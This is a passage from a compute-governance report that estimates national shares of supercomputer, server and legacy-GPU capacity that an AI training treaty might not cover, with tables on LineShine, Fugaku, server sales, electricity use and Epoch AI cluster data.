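- LineShine, in China, reaches 2.198 EFLOP/s.
- Fugaku, in Japan, reaches 0.442 EFLOP/s.
- Sunway TaihuLight, in China, reached 0.093 EFLOP/s and led the list until 2017. It would still rank in the top 50 if its owners have kept it on the list.

Most of the remaining CPU-only machines are probably in the bottom 400, so their capacity can be estimated from the ranking's thresholds. The machine in 100th place reaches 22.74 petaflops per second (PFLOP/s, a thousandth of an EFLOP/s), and the one in 500th place reaches 2.857. A smooth curve between those two points gives an average of about 7 PFLOP/s for the bottom 400. The same method gives a total for the whole list within 3% of the published one, so the curve describes the ranking fairly well.

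About 190 of them are outside China, which gives a combined speed of around 1.3 EFLOP/s. The table divides that speed among countries in proportion to their total number of systems. It puts China's smaller CPU-only machines, including TaihuLight, at 0.15 EFLOP/s, since all the Chinese machines on the list before LineShine totaled only about 0.3 EFLOP/s.

| Country or region | CPU-only Linpack speed (EFLOP/s) | Share | Share without LineShine |
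|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2.35 | 57% | 8% |
| Japan | 0.56 | 14% | 29% |
| United States | 0.45 | 11% | 23% |
| Europe | 0.43 | 10% | 22% |
| All others | 0.33 | 8% | 17% |

By this estimate, CPU-only machines supply about 4.1 EFLOP/s, or a fifth of the list's performance. LineShine accounts for more than half of this CPU-only total. Two-thirds of the total comes from measured results for the three named machines, and the other third is based on the assumption that CPU-only machines are equally common and equally large in every country outside China.

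That assumption may understate the American figure. Eastmoney's *TOP500新增28套超算* lists five new CPU-only machines from the November list, including two that belong to the American military, the Navy's Manta and the Army Corps of Engineers' Barfoot. The others are in South Korea, Japan and Germany. If American CPU-only machines are twice as large as the average, the American figure rises to 0.9 EFLOP/s, which is still less than half of LineShine's.

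The CPU-only group is also shrinking because the threshold for making the list is rising, so its decline is a poor measure of how much hardware exists. Of the 28 machines that dropped off the list in November, 24 were CPU-only and 14 were in China, by Eastmoney's count. Most had Intel processors from 2017 to 2019, and many may still be running.

### LineShine's design

LineShine entered the list in first place in June 2026. It is at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, which began developing it in 2023 with the Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center. Each of its 22,680 nodes has two Chinese LX2 processors, and each processor has 304 Arm-architecture cores, for a total of 13.79 million cores.

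The LX2 is a CPU, but unusually, each of its cores contains a matrix unit, a circuit that multiplies blocks of numbers at once, as an AI accelerator does. This raises the number of FP64 operations a core can complete per clock cycle. Calculated from published peak performance, that number is 8 in TaihuLight, 32 in Fugaku and 128 in LineShine. The LX2 also has 32 GB of high-bandwidth memory in the same package as the processor, in addition to 256 GB of ordinary memory.

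An LX2 has a 16-bit peak of 241 TFLOP/s, about a quarter of an H100's, and uses roughly the same power (690 watts). The whole machine has a 16-bit peak of about 11 EFLOP/s, or 11,000 H100-equivalents. Just 33 of its nodes together would exceed the MIRI draft's registration limit.

LineShine, the largest machine in the CPU-only group, is also the one that a treaty's drafters could most easily reclassify. Whether a treaty would cover it depends on how the treaty defines an AI chip. A treaty that listed accelerators by name or excluded CPUs would not cover it. The MIRI draft is harder to apply, because the LX2 has both the large memory and the matrix units that Scher and colleagues would use to identify an AI chip. On the broad reading of the draft, LineShine would have to be registered in any case.

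A treaty that tracks chips from the factory would also have difficulty counting LX2s if a Chinese company designed and made them, because the American, Taiwanese and Dutch supply-chain bottlenecks that help inspectors trace an H100 would help much less. Dongarra, who helps compile TOP500, notes that the processor's manufacturer and fabrication process have not been stated. ITPro's *A Chinese supercomputer just secured first place on the Top500 list* reports that the market-research firm Jon Peddie Research described the chip as Huawei's.

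### Benchmark results

The table compares LineShine with the fastest American machine and with Fugaku, which according to ServeTheHome (2026) was the fastest CPU-only supercomputer before LineShine. Machines run far slower on the HPCG benchmark than on Linpack because HPCG is limited mainly by memory and communication.

| | LineShine | El Capitan | Fugaku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | China | United States | Japan |
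| Accelerators | None | AMD MI300A | None |
| FP64 peak (EFLOP/s) | 2.74 | 2.82 | 0.54 |
| Linpack (EFLOP/s) | 2.198 | 1.809 | 0.442 |
| HPL-MxP, mixed precision (EFLOP/s) | 7.92 | 16.7 | 2.0 |
| HPCG (EFLOP/s) | 0.022 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| Power (MW) | 42.2 | 29.7 | 29.9 |

LineShine is about 20% faster than El Capitan in FP64 but less than half as fast in mixed precision. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) attributes this to the lack of dedicated low-precision accelerators, which leaves LineShine only 3.6 times faster in mixed precision than in FP64. Mixed-precision speed is more relevant to AI training, and three American machines are faster than LineShine by that measure.

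Its result of 7.92 EFLOP/s is still 72% of its 16-bit peak, so the matrix units can run close to their rated speed on a suitable problem. The network is not an obvious obstacle either, since each node has 1.6 terabits per second of bandwidth, 64 times the threshold for counting separate machines as one cluster in the MIRI draft. Dongarra also reports that the machine's software library is compatible with PyTorch, the most common software for training AI models.

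### Measured training on LineShine

Press reports describe one training run on LineShine, for a 6.3-billion-parameter model that processes Earth-observation data. The run sustained 1.54 EFLOP/s and peaked at 2.16 EFLOP/s. It used 40,960 processors with 304 cores each, or 12.45 million cores, though some of the reports omit the first digit and give 2.45 million. Dongarra also gives 12.45 million cores for other applications that ran on 20,480 nodes.

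Those processors have a combined 16-bit peak of 9.9 EFLOP/s. If the run used 16-bit numbers, its utilisation averaged about 16%, roughly half the 30% assumed for accelerator clusters, and reached 22% at best. If much of the arithmetic was in FP32, the hardware was working closer to its limit than these percentages suggest.

At 30% utilisation, about 5,200 H100s would sustain the same 1.54 EFLOP/s. This figure is a better guide to LineShine's value for training than its 11,000 H100-equivalents on paper, although the measurement comes from only one model. Language models may run better or worse, depending on how well programmers adapt their code to the matrix units. Dongarra reports that such adaptation made attention, a central operation in language models, nearly 14 times as fast on average as the best earlier method. Even at the measured rate, the machine would reach the MIRI ceiling of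 10^24 FLOP in about a week.

Dongarra describes other applications, including a weather model run on 20,000 nodes and a search for drug candidates run on 20,480. These suggest that the operators can keep most of the machine working on one job. Scaling efficiency averaged 84% across applications, meaning that adding processors gave 84% of the ideal increase in speed. That figure appears to come from the machine's developers, who had reason to present their best cases, and two of the largest runs fell to 66%.

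### Fugaku as a precedent

Researchers had trained a language model on a CPU-only supercomputer before LineShine existed. Fugaku, at the RIKEN research institute in Kobe, has 158,976 nodes, each with a single 48-core Fujitsu processor. In 2024, RIKEN and a group of Japanese universities and companies released Fugaku-LLM, a model with 13 billion parameters. They trained it on about 380 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), using 13,824 nodes, or 9% of the machine.

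Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the run used about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. That is three times the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold but only 3% of its ceiling. The project shows that a CPU-only machine can train a language model of useful size, but not that it can do so efficiently.

LineShine is five times as fast as Fugaku on Linpack, with one-seventh as many nodes and 41% more power. It performs 52 billion FP64 operations per second per watt, compared with 15 billion for Fugaku and 61 billion for El Capitan. In FP64 at least, a CPU with matrix units is no longer far behind an accelerator in efficiency.

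### The jump in China's listed share

China's listed machines made up about 2% of the ranking's performance in mid-2025. The same share of the November 2025 list's total of 14.99 EFLOP/s would be 0.30 EFLOP/s. The Star's comparison of China's computing power with its listed supercomputers implies almost the same amount, 0.31 EFLOP/s.

LineShine added 2.20 EFLOP/s to China's 0.30, raising the country's total to 2.50 EFLOP/s. The whole list reached 18.73 EFLOP/s in June 2026, so China's share became 13%. LineShine also accounted for 59% of the list's growth in the six months to June.

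The number of Chinese systems on the list fell from 47 in June 2025 to 30 in June 2026 and 18 in November 2026. The machines that dropped off in November accounted for only about 0.04 EFLOP/s, and China's share slipped to about 12.6%. China's only new entry that month, a China Telecom cloud system, combines Hygon CPUs with accelerators from the Chinese company MetaX, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026).

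China's share rose sixfold because one operator submitted one result, although a rise that large would normally indicate a vast building programme. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the Top500 with a CPU-only supercomputer* interprets the submission as a bid for recognition and a demonstration that American sanctions have not stopped China from building leading machines with its own parts. If that is right, the operators of other Chinese machines may have no similar reason to submit results.

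### Unlisted Chinese supercomputers

China had exascale machines, those capable of at least 1 EFLOP/s, several years before LineShine appeared. In November 2022, The Next Platform's *Testing The Mettle Of The Top Supercomputing Iron On Earth* described two that existed but were not on the list, including OceanLight, the successor to TaihuLight. The Next Platform expected both to outrank the leader at the time, America's Frontier, which had a Linpack speed of 1.1 EFLOP/s. In 2025, insideHPC's *TOP500* referred to several exascale-class Chinese systems and stated that China no longer took part.

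If the owners of two Chinese machines of at least 1.1 EFLOP/s had submitted them in November 2026, China's listed total would have nearly doubled, and its share would have been about 21% instead of 12.6%.

CAICT's figures give some support for part of this capacity. Its count of Chinese supercomputers, which is not limited to TOP500 entries, rose by 3 EFLOP/s in FP32 between 2020 and 2023, or about 1.5 EFLOP/s in FP64. That increase could include one exascale machine but hardly two. Either CAICT omitted at least one machine, or the outside estimates are too high.

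For uncovered compute, OceanLight is probably the more important of the two because its predecessor, TaihuLight, has no separate accelerators. A CPU machine with a Linpack speed of 1.1 EFLOP/s might have an FP64 peak of 1.5 EFLOP/s. On paper, that would equal 3,000 to 6,000 H100s, depending on how well its processors handle 16-bit numbers. These estimates leave out CNIS, an unlisted Chinese system mentioned in a 2026 paper.

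LineShine was not listed until it debuted in first place. TOP500 (2026) noted in November that no other large Chinese system had been reported since, but China may have large systems that it has not submitted.

### Unlisted machines elsewhere

Some American operators stay off the list too. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) names the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, in Illinois, as one, alongside China's national laboratories. But American secrecy is less of a problem for the ranking than Chinese secrecy, because even the American nuclear-weapons laboratories submit results. One of them has El Capitan and also listed Sierra, which did classified work. Intelligence agencies may have large unlisted machines.

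The only available upper bound for Russia is 17 EFLOP/s in FP32, a very loose figure derived from CAICT's 2021 ranking. This is hundreds of times the FP64 speed of the country's listed supercomputers, but the gap is mostly due to ordinary servers and how loose the bound is, so it is not evidence of a large hidden supercomputer.

Commercial AI clusters are by far the TOP500's largest omission. Tom's Hardware's *AMD supercomputers take gold and silver in latest Top500* noted that the June 2025 list lacked the machines that companies such as xAI and OpenAI use. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the two largest sites it tracks, SpaceX's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, together hold the equivalent of 2.1 million H100s. At peak FP64 speed, about 290,000 H100s would match the Linpack speed of the entire TOP500.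 But almost all of the hardware missing from the list is AI accelerators, which a treaty would cover, so its absence has little effect on an estimate of uncovered compute.

The absence of ordinary commercial servers matters more. Companies used to submit them in large numbers. The Next Platform (2017) complained that many entries did little conventional supercomputing while real supercomputers were missing, and guessed that the world had about 100 times as many large machines as the list could hold. Companies now submit far fewer. Industrial systems on the list fell from 258 in November 2021 to 146 five years later, according to Eastmoney, and Chinese systems fell from 173 to 18. Yet CAICT's estimate of China's general-purpose capacity rose by almost half between 2021 and 2023 alone.

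The CPU-only machines on the November 2026 list have a combined FP32 peak of about 11 EFLOP/s, half of it from LineShine. Together they equal about 2% of CAICT's 2023 figure for the world's general-purpose capacity. LineShine alone equals 2 to 3% of China's general-purpose capacity at the end of 2025, but the whole machine is in one building and can work on a single job.

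## Indirect measures of where the world's servers are

Ordinary servers supply nearly all of the world's general-purpose capacity, but no census counts them by country. Researchers instead use quantities that tend to rise with the number of servers, such as sales, electricity use, data-centre buildings and website certificates. The United States' share of the world total ranges from 26% to 67% depending on the measure, and China's from 1% to 33%.

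### Estimates of installed servers

The nearest thing to a census is a set of estimates that the research firm Omdia made for the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation. The Institute's *State of Compute Access 2024* (2024) covers 67 countries. The counts below come from charts of the Institute's data in *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), by the Japanese bank MUFG. The rates per 1,000 people come from the Federal Reserve's *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* (2025).

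| Country | Installed servers (millions) | Servers per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 33.4 | 99.9 |
| China | 21.2 | 14.8 |
| United Kingdom | 2.7 | 40 |
| Germany | 2.5 | 30.4 |
| Japan | 2.2 | 17.6 |
| India | 2.0 | Not given |
| France | 1.6 | 25 |
| Canada | 1.2 | 30.6 |
| Italy | about 0.55, from the rate | 9.3 |

These nine countries have about 67 million servers. CAICT's figures for 2023 suggest a world total of 78 million (497 EFLOPS of general-purpose capacity divided by an average of 6.4 TFLOP/s per server). That would leave 11 million for all other countries and give the United States 43% of the world's servers and China 27%.

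The Tony Blair Institute also puts 60% of the world's servers in Europe and North America, which would be 47 million. Subtracting the United States and Canada leaves about 12 million in Europe. Britain has 2.7 million of those, and Switzerland, Norway and other countries outside the European Union have some too. The EU therefore probably has about 9 million servers, or 12% of the world's total.

Server counts give a ten-year-old machine the same weight as a new one, so they understate the capacity of countries that replace their hardware quickly. An executive at the chipmaker AMD told the Tony Blair Institute that some customers had replaced 15 servers with three. In the latest year of the data, Britain's count fell from 2.95 million to 2.7 million, Japan's fell by 200,000, and China's also fell, even though other sources show its general-purpose capacity growing. The Institute itself expects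 server counts to become a less useful indicator.

The Chinese figure may also be too low. According to official statistics, China's data centres had more than 25 million servers at the end of 2023, at least 18% more than Omdia's estimate for the whole country.

### Server sales by region

IDC's quarterly tracker adds up manufacturers' revenue from servers in each region. The latest figures, for the second quarter of 2026, are in *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion in the Second Quarter* (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026).

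| Region | Server revenue ($ billion) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 112.2 | 67% |
| China | 26.4 | 16% |
| Asia-Pacific without China and Japan | 10.9 | 7% |
| Western Europe | 9.1 | 5% |
| Central and Eastern Europe | 0.7 | 0.4% |
| All others | 7.0 | 4% |

Most of this money was spent on AI hardware. Servers with GPUs brought in $87.4 billion, servers with other accelerators $27.5 billion, and non-accelerated servers $51.4 billion, or 31% of the total. But a GPU server cost about $170,200 on average and a non-accelerated one nearly $13,000, which implies that manufacturers sold about 510,000 GPU servers and 4 million non-accelerated ones in the quarter. Shares of total revenue therefore mostly show who is buying AI servers.

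Stolarski and colleagues split sales by type of server only for the world as a whole, but two sets of IDC figures allow a rough regional split for the first quarter of 2026. Seminara and Fernandez (2026) put total server revenue at $122.6 billion. Cyprus Mail's *AI boom lifts worldwide server revenue to $122.6bn* (2026) attributes $79.6 billion of that to the United States and $19.2 billion to China. IDC (2026) puts spending on AI infrastructure at $67.9 billion in the United States, or 75.7% of the world total, and $7.8 billion in China. Servers made up 97.6% of AI infrastructure spending worldwide. Assuming the same percentage in every country, subtracting spending on AI servers from total server revenue gives the following estimates for other servers:

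| | All servers ($ billion) | AI servers ($ billion) | Remainder ($ billion) | Share of remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 79.6 | 66.3 | 13.3 | 38% |
| China | 19.2 | 7.6 | 11.6 | 33% |
| All others | 23.8 | 13.7 | 10.1 | 29% |

The United States accounts for 65% of server purchases and China for 16%. When AI servers are excluded, the American share falls to 38% and China's rises to 33%.

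The American remainder is a small difference between two large numbers, so a 5% error in IDC's figure for American AI spending would change the remainder by a quarter. IDC also counts some servers without GPUs as AI infrastructure, so the subtraction removes some CPU machines. IDC classes a server as non-accelerated if its owner adds the accelerator after buying it, which causes a smaller error in the other direction.

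Sales measure what countries are adding rather than what they already have, and a single quarter can be unusual. China accounted for almost a fifth of world revenue in the third quarter of 2025, according to Seminara and Fernandez (2025), compared with 16% in each of the first two quarters of 2026. Revenue shares also depend on prices. The average non-accelerated server cost a third more in mid-2026 than a year earlier, mainly because memory had become expensive, so buyers who order a lot of memory now count for more. A revenue share would also overstate the capacity added by any country that pays more for servers of the same speed.

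### Electricity use

A server uses electricity where it is installed, whoever bought it, so electricity use should be a better guide to location than sales. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, with 45% of this in the United States, 25% in China and 15% in Europe. REGlobal, which reprints the agency's analysis, lists about 180 TWh for the United States and 100 TWh for China. Growth forecasts in the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* imply about 19 TWh for Japan. The world total rose to 485 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Electricity use grew by 50% that year at AI-focused data centres and by 17% at data centres overall.

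Data centre electricity figures also include AI hardware, which has to be subtracted. Servers use about 60% of a data centre's electricity, and cooling, storage and networks use most of the rest. The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that accelerated servers used 24% of server electricity in 2024. By those percentages, servers used about 249 TWh that year, of which accelerated servers used 60 TWh and conventional servers 189 TWh.

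Doing the same for each country requires an assumption about where the accelerated servers are. MUFG, using data from Epoch AI, gives the United States 75% of advanced AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union less than 5%. If the electricity used by accelerated servers is divided in the same proportions, the United States accounts for 36% of the electricity used by conventional servers, China 28% and Europe 18%.

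The Federal Reserve uses a different Epoch AI dataset, which covers individual AI supercomputers. At the end of 2024 the United States had 62% of the observed capacity and China 23%, although the data cover only 10 to 20% of the world's total. Using these shares raises the estimated American share of electricity used for conventional computing to 40% and lowers the Chinese share to 25%. The likely ranges are therefore 36 to 40% for the United States and 25 to 28% for China. China's AI chips probably use more electricity for the same capacity, which favours the lower end of its range.

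This correction will become more important because the IEA projects that electricity use will rise by 30% a year for accelerated servers and 9% for conventional ones up to 2030. Each country's share of the total will therefore depend increasingly on its AI hardware.

Even with AI removed, electricity is an imperfect measure of computing capacity:

- Old servers do less arithmetic per unit of electricity, so the measure overstates countries with old equipment.
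- Large cloud data centres use as little as 0.15 kWh for cooling and other overheads per kWh of computing, while companies' own server rooms may use a full kWh. This also overstates countries with many small, older facilities.
- An idle server in a modern data centre draws about 35% of its maximum power. Small company data centres use less than 20% of their capacity on average and the largest cloud sites up to 50%, so a country whose servers are busy seems to have more of them.

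The first two of these biases probably understate the United States, which has the largest cloud companies, and the third overstates it.

The national figures are also mostly modelled rather than metered. The IEA says data collection on data centres is limited, and it builds its historical estimates on server data from IDC, Omdia and the research firm SemiAnalysis, so its electricity shares are not fully independent of the sales figures or the Omdia counts.

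Other organisations' estimates differ considerably. E&E News' *Data centers’ global power consumption jumps 17%* reports 2025 figures from the International Data Center Authority, a think tank, of 256 TWh for the United States and 74.4 TWh for China, a ratio of 3.4 to one, which is nearly double the IEA's ratio. Open Legal Blog Archive's *The IEA Electricity 2024* (2024) reports that China's State Grid Energy Research Institute expected Chinese demand to double between 2020 and 2030 to 400 TWh. This implies about 200 TWh in 2020, twice the IEA's later figure for 2024. The definitions probably differ, but estimates for China that range from 74 to 200 TWh leave its share very uncertain.

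### Data-centre counts and secure internet servers

Counts of data centres are easy to find but are a poor measure of capacity. MUFG lists 5,427 data centres in the United States and 449 in China, a ratio of twelve to one, although the United States has only 1.6 times as many servers. On these figures, the average data centre would have about 47,000 servers in China and 6,000 in the United States. This gap is more likely to come from directories missing many Chinese sites than from Chinese data centres being eight times as large. The Federal Reserve (2025) gives lower counts for 2024, with 4,049 data centres in the United States, about 2,250 in the European Union and 379 in China.

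The electrical capacity of co-location data centres, which rent space to other companies, is a better measure because it takes size into account. The World Bank's *Compute* puts the United States at nearly 40% of this capacity and China at 7%, though the United States has only 26% of the buildings. But co-location and service-provider sites make up only about a third of the world's data-centre capacity. The rest is in companies' own data centres and those of the big cloud providers, so the measure understates the capacity of countries where organisations mostly build their own.

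The World Bank also reports that the United States had 50% of the world's secure internet servers in 2024. Other high-income countries had 41%, including 10% in Germany, while China had 1%. Despite its name, the indicator counts the certificates that let a browser open an encrypted connection to a website, not the machines. One server can host thousands of small websites, each with its own certificate, while a bank with 10,000 servers may need only a few certificates for its public pages. A supercomputer or a factory's internal system may have none that an outside survey can detect.

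Germany therefore has ten times as many secure internet servers as China, even though China has more than eight times as many installed servers as Germany. The American share of secure internet servers, 50%, is close to its 43% share of installed servers, but probably by coincidence. The indicator measures how many encrypted websites a country hosts, so it is unsuitable for estimating how much training the country's processors could do.

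### A worked allocation

The following example splits one world total among countries, first by electricity and then by sales, to show how much the choice of measure matters. The total is CAICT's 2023 figure of 497 EFLOPS at FP32, equivalent to 78 million conventional servers at 6.4 TFLOP/s each.

Two other figures suggest that a total of 78 million servers is realistic. Manufacturers sold about 4 million non-accelerated servers in the second quarter of 2026, and at that rate they would replace all 78 million in about five years. If conventional servers used 189 TWh in 2024, each of the 78 million drew about 280 watts on average, which is reasonable for a lightly used two-processor machine.

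The electricity shares are for 2024. The sales shares for all servers are for the second quarter of 2026, and those for servers without AI are for the first quarter. IDC and the IEA both report on Europe rather than the European Union, so the Union's shares in the table are three-quarters of the European figures, in line with the server counts.

| | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
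| Electricity, all data centres | 45%, 224 EFLOPS | 25%, 124 EFLOPS | 11%, 55 EFLOPS |
| Sales, all servers | 67%, 333 EFLOPS | 16%, 80 EFLOPS | 4%, 20 EFLOPS |
| Electricity, conventional servers | 38%, 189 EFLOPS | 27%, 134 EFLOPS | 14%, 70 EFLOPS |
| Sales, without AI servers | 38%, 189 EFLOPS | 33%, 164 EFLOPS | 7%, 35 EFLOPS |

These numbers are an illustration, not an estimate of what each country has. The calculation treats servers everywhere as equally fast and applies shares from 2024 and 2026 to a total for 2023.

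With AI hardware included, the estimate based on sales is 50% higher than the one based on electricity for the United States, and less than half as high for the European Union. The ratio of the United States to China is 1.8 by electricity and 4.2 by sales. Separating out AI hardware brings the two measures much closer. They then match exactly for the United States, which is luck given the error in the sales figure, and differ by about a fifth for China.

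The European Union's result still varies by a factor of two. Part of the reason is that Europe's non-AI sales figure is the least reliable in the table. IDC reports $5.1 billion of AI spending in Western Europe in the first quarter of 2026, but the total it is subtracted from has to be estimated from the region's second-quarter sales. The gap may also be real. If European organisations keep servers longer than others do, they will have a larger share of electricity use than of new purchases, and their share of the world's capacity will fall as other countries buy faster machines.

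For the United States and China, the adjusted shares are close to CAICT's 36% and 28%. This agreement provides only limited confirmation because CAICT also uses IDC's shipment data, so an error in IDC's count of Chinese purchases could affect all the results in the same direction.

### Russia

Russia is missing from Omdia's published country figures above, and IDC does not report it separately. MUFG lists 251 Russian data centres, about 2% of the world's. Two countries have similar numbers of data centres: Canada has 337, with an average of about 3,600 servers in each, and Japan has 222, with an average of about 9,900. At those rates Russia would have between 0.9 and 2.5 million servers, or 6 to 16 EFLOPS at FP32. This is 1 to 3% of the world total, and the top of the range is just under the ceiling of 17 EFLOPS derived from CAICT's figures for 2020.

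Sales figures suggest a number near the bottom of that range. IDC reported $0.7 billion in server revenue for Central and Eastern Europe in the second quarter of 2026. Even if IDC counts Russia in that region and Russian buyers spent all of that money on non-accelerated servers at the average price, they would have bought about 54,000 servers that quarter, or 1.3 million over six years at the same rate. The recorded Russian total must be far smaller, because the region's sales had nearly doubled in the previous year and much of the revenue certainly came from Poland, Czechia and other countries.

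Recorded sales have been an unreliable guide to Russia's servers since 2022, when sanctions cut off most direct purchases from Western manufacturers. If a dealer in another country resells a server to Russia, sales figures count it in the country where the manufacturer sold it. Import records would be more useful because they count equipment when it enters Russia, whoever sold it. They would still need to be checked against the exports of Russia's trading partners, and a server's customs value does not show how fast it is. Sanctions also give Russian owners a reason to keep old machines running, so the average Russian server is probably slower than 6.4 TFLOP/s.

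### Hosting hubs and foreign-owned clouds

Electricity use shows where servers are, but often not who controls them. According to the World Bank, Ireland and the Netherlands have so many data centres for their size that both have at times paused new construction to protect their power grids, as has Singapore. Much of this hardware serves customers in other countries, and American companies own much of it.

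The mix of servers in these hubs is also changing. The Tony Blair Institute reports forecasts that spending on servers will grow more than ten times as fast as the number of servers in Ireland, the Netherlands and Switzerland, and about three times as fast in Britain. This gap is expected because operators are replacing many general-purpose servers with fewer AI servers. A hub's electricity use could therefore stay the same or rise while its stock of ordinary servers shrinks.

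Three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have two-thirds of the world cloud market, and the World Bank attributes 87% of cloud exports to the United States. OVHcloud, a French company and Europe's largest public cloud provider, had revenue of $1 billion in 2024, compared with $117 billion for Amazon's cloud business. Trade statistics miss most of this activity, probably in part because the American companies serve many foreign customers from data centres abroad. Recorded American exports of cloud and data-storage services were $8.3 billion in 2023, only 4% of the three companies' cloud revenue.

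Counting servers by owner instead of location could change the country split substantially. The IEA estimates that data centres run by the largest cloud and internet companies make up 37% of the world's capacity. If the proportion is the same in the European Union and American companies own two-thirds of that share, they own about a quarter of the Union's capacity, or about 17 of the 70 EFLOPS that the electricity method assigns to it. Counting by owner would then reduce the Union's total to 53 EFLOPS and raise the American total from 189 to 206, before adding American-owned servers elsewhere.

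The shift may be larger for ordinary servers than for AI hardware. The Tony Blair Institute reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google used to build large campuses for general-purpose servers and storage in countries such as Mexico, but in 2024 turned to building AI clusters in the United States. Ownership of AI computing is also more concentrated than ownership of ordinary servers. Deloitte cites Oxford Internet Institute research that found American and Chinese companies manage 90% of AI computing, whereas businesses and public bodies run many ordinary servers in their own data centres.

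Chinese companies also have servers abroad. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has invested in Malaysia. The country's data centres in Johor meet demand from neighbouring Singapore, which stopped approving new data centres for three years from 2019.

Host governments do not always control the servers on their soil. In 2017 Estonia opened a "data embassy" in Luxembourg. Estonia owns the servers, which hold backups of government data, and Luxembourg has agreed to give the site the same rights as a conventional embassy. Monaco set up a similar site there in 2021. Both sites are too small to affect a training limit, but a treaty that makes each host responsible for the hardware on its territory would have to address servers that another government legally controls.

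## Older data-centre GPUs, graphics cards and personal computers by country

The estimates for ordinary servers leave out the GPUs that data centres bought several years ago and still run, and the graphics cards in tens of millions of personal computers. Both can train a model much faster than a server CPU, and a treaty that listed current AI accelerators by name could leave them out.

The V100, which Nvidia released in 2017, performs about 125 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, an eighth of an H100's speed. Its successor, the A100, performs 312 TFLOP/s, just under a third of an H100's speed. At 30% utilisation, about 850 V100s or 340 A100s could reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in a year.

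### Epoch AI's database of GPU clusters

The best public record of where GPUs are is Epoch AI's database of more than 500 GPU clusters and supercomputers. Its researchers searched Google for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster" for the years 2019 to 2025, and used the language model GPT-4o to extract the names of machines from the resulting articles. They added machines from TOP500, MLPerf benchmark results and marketplaces that rent out GPUs, then looked up each cluster's chips, owner, location and starting date by hand. If nobody had reported a cluster's speed, they estimated it by multiplying the number of chips by the speed of each chip.

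The database covered an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's GPU cluster performance in March 2025. Epoch AI considers the overall distribution broadly representative, although coverage varies between companies, sectors and types of hardware. The search method is more likely to find clusters that have been publicised. A bank or university with 200 old GPUs has little reason to announce them, so the smaller holdings that matter for legacy GPUs are the most likely to be missing. For Chinese clusters, Epoch AI removes names and links and rounds the figures to one significant digit to protect its sources.

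Epoch AI estimates that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of world GPU cluster performance and China had 15%. Germany, Japan and France, long among the leaders in scientific supercomputing, had only small shares. The Federal Reserve's figures for the end of 2024, 62% for the United States and 23% for China, appear to come from the same database under its earlier name, "AI Supercomputers".

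A few new clusters can change these shares substantially. xAI's Colossus, in Memphis, had 200,000 H100s and H200s by February 2025. Their combined 16-bit peak was about 200 EFLOP/s, more than twice that of all the large clusters in the database running at the end of 2022. The overall shares therefore reflect recent accelerators, which a treaty would cover.

Epoch AI has since retired the database in favour of its catalogue of large AI data centres, which is even less likely to include old GPUs.

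### The split for older GPUs

The database does not list chip types for most Chinese clusters, but it usually lists when they started running. Nvidia began shipping the H100 around October 2022, according to Epoch AI's separate study of chip sales, so nearly all clusters running by the end of that year use older chips.

The table covers early clusters that Epoch AI rates at more than about 1,100 H100-equivalents. It leaves out probable duplicates, machines that have been switched off and entries that may combine several sites. Epoch AI's rating compares chips in their fastest number format, usually 8-bit, so a V100 counts for half as many H100-equivalents as it would in a 16-bit comparison. All speeds in the table are 16-bit.

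| Country or region | Clusters | 16-bit peak (EFLOP/s) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10 | 45 | 57% |
| China | 4 | 23 | 29% |
| European Union | 3 | 10 | 13% |
| Location not given | 1 | 1 | 2% |

The American share is well below Epoch AI's figure of three-quarters for all generations of chips, and the Chinese share is about twice Epoch AI's figure. The direction of both differences makes sense, because American companies bought most of the accelerators sold after 2022 and export controls limited Chinese purchases.

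Eighteen clusters are too few for precise shares. Rounding alone could put the Chinese share between 27% and 34%. The Chinese total also includes about 6 EFLOP/s for OceanLight, the unlisted supercomputer that should probably be counted with the CPU machines. Without it, the shares are 61% for the United States, 23% for China and 14% for the European Union.

The size threshold also excludes most of the oldest hardware. A V100 cluster needed more than 17,000 cards to pass it, and only two did. They were Summit, which has been retired, and a 22,000-card cluster that Meta built in 2017, which may also have closed. The table is therefore evidence about large clusters from 2020 to 2022, and provides little information about the V100s spread among universities and companies.

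Ownership of these machines differs by region. All three European clusters (Leonardo in Italy, LUMI in Finland and JUWELS Booster in Germany) belong to public research bodies. Eight of the ten American clusters belong to companies, including the one with about 25,000 A100s that Microsoft built for OpenAI to train GPT-4. A European government would have fewer owners to deal with, but those owners have much less hardware.

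### A100 counts and sales

The ten largest A100 clusters in the United States, including those that started after 2022, have a total of about 124,000 A100s. Leonardo in Italy and JUWELS Booster in Germany have a total of 17,600. Two clusters with no stated country have about 14,000 more.

Some of these entries are uncertain. The largest, with 32,768 A100s, is based on an announcement by the cloud company Oracle that its clusters could now grow to that size. Epoch AI notes that there is little direct evidence that Oracle built one that large. The trading firm XTX Markets has reported 20,000 GPUs without giving the split between A100s and V100s, so the count above is based on an assumed even split.

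Nvidia's revenue gives a rough idea of how much the database misses. Epoch AI's sales study puts Nvidia's AI computing revenue at $11.3 billion between February 2022 and January 2023, when the A100 was the dominant product, and the price of an A100 at $10,000 to $15,000. If A100s accounted for nearly all of that revenue, Nvidia sold roughly 0.7 to 1.1 million of them that year, equivalent to 220,000 to 350,000 H100s. The 156,000 A100s in the large clusters above would be 14 to 22% of those sales, which is close to the database's overall coverage. The comparison is approximate because some of the chips in the clusters were sold in other years.

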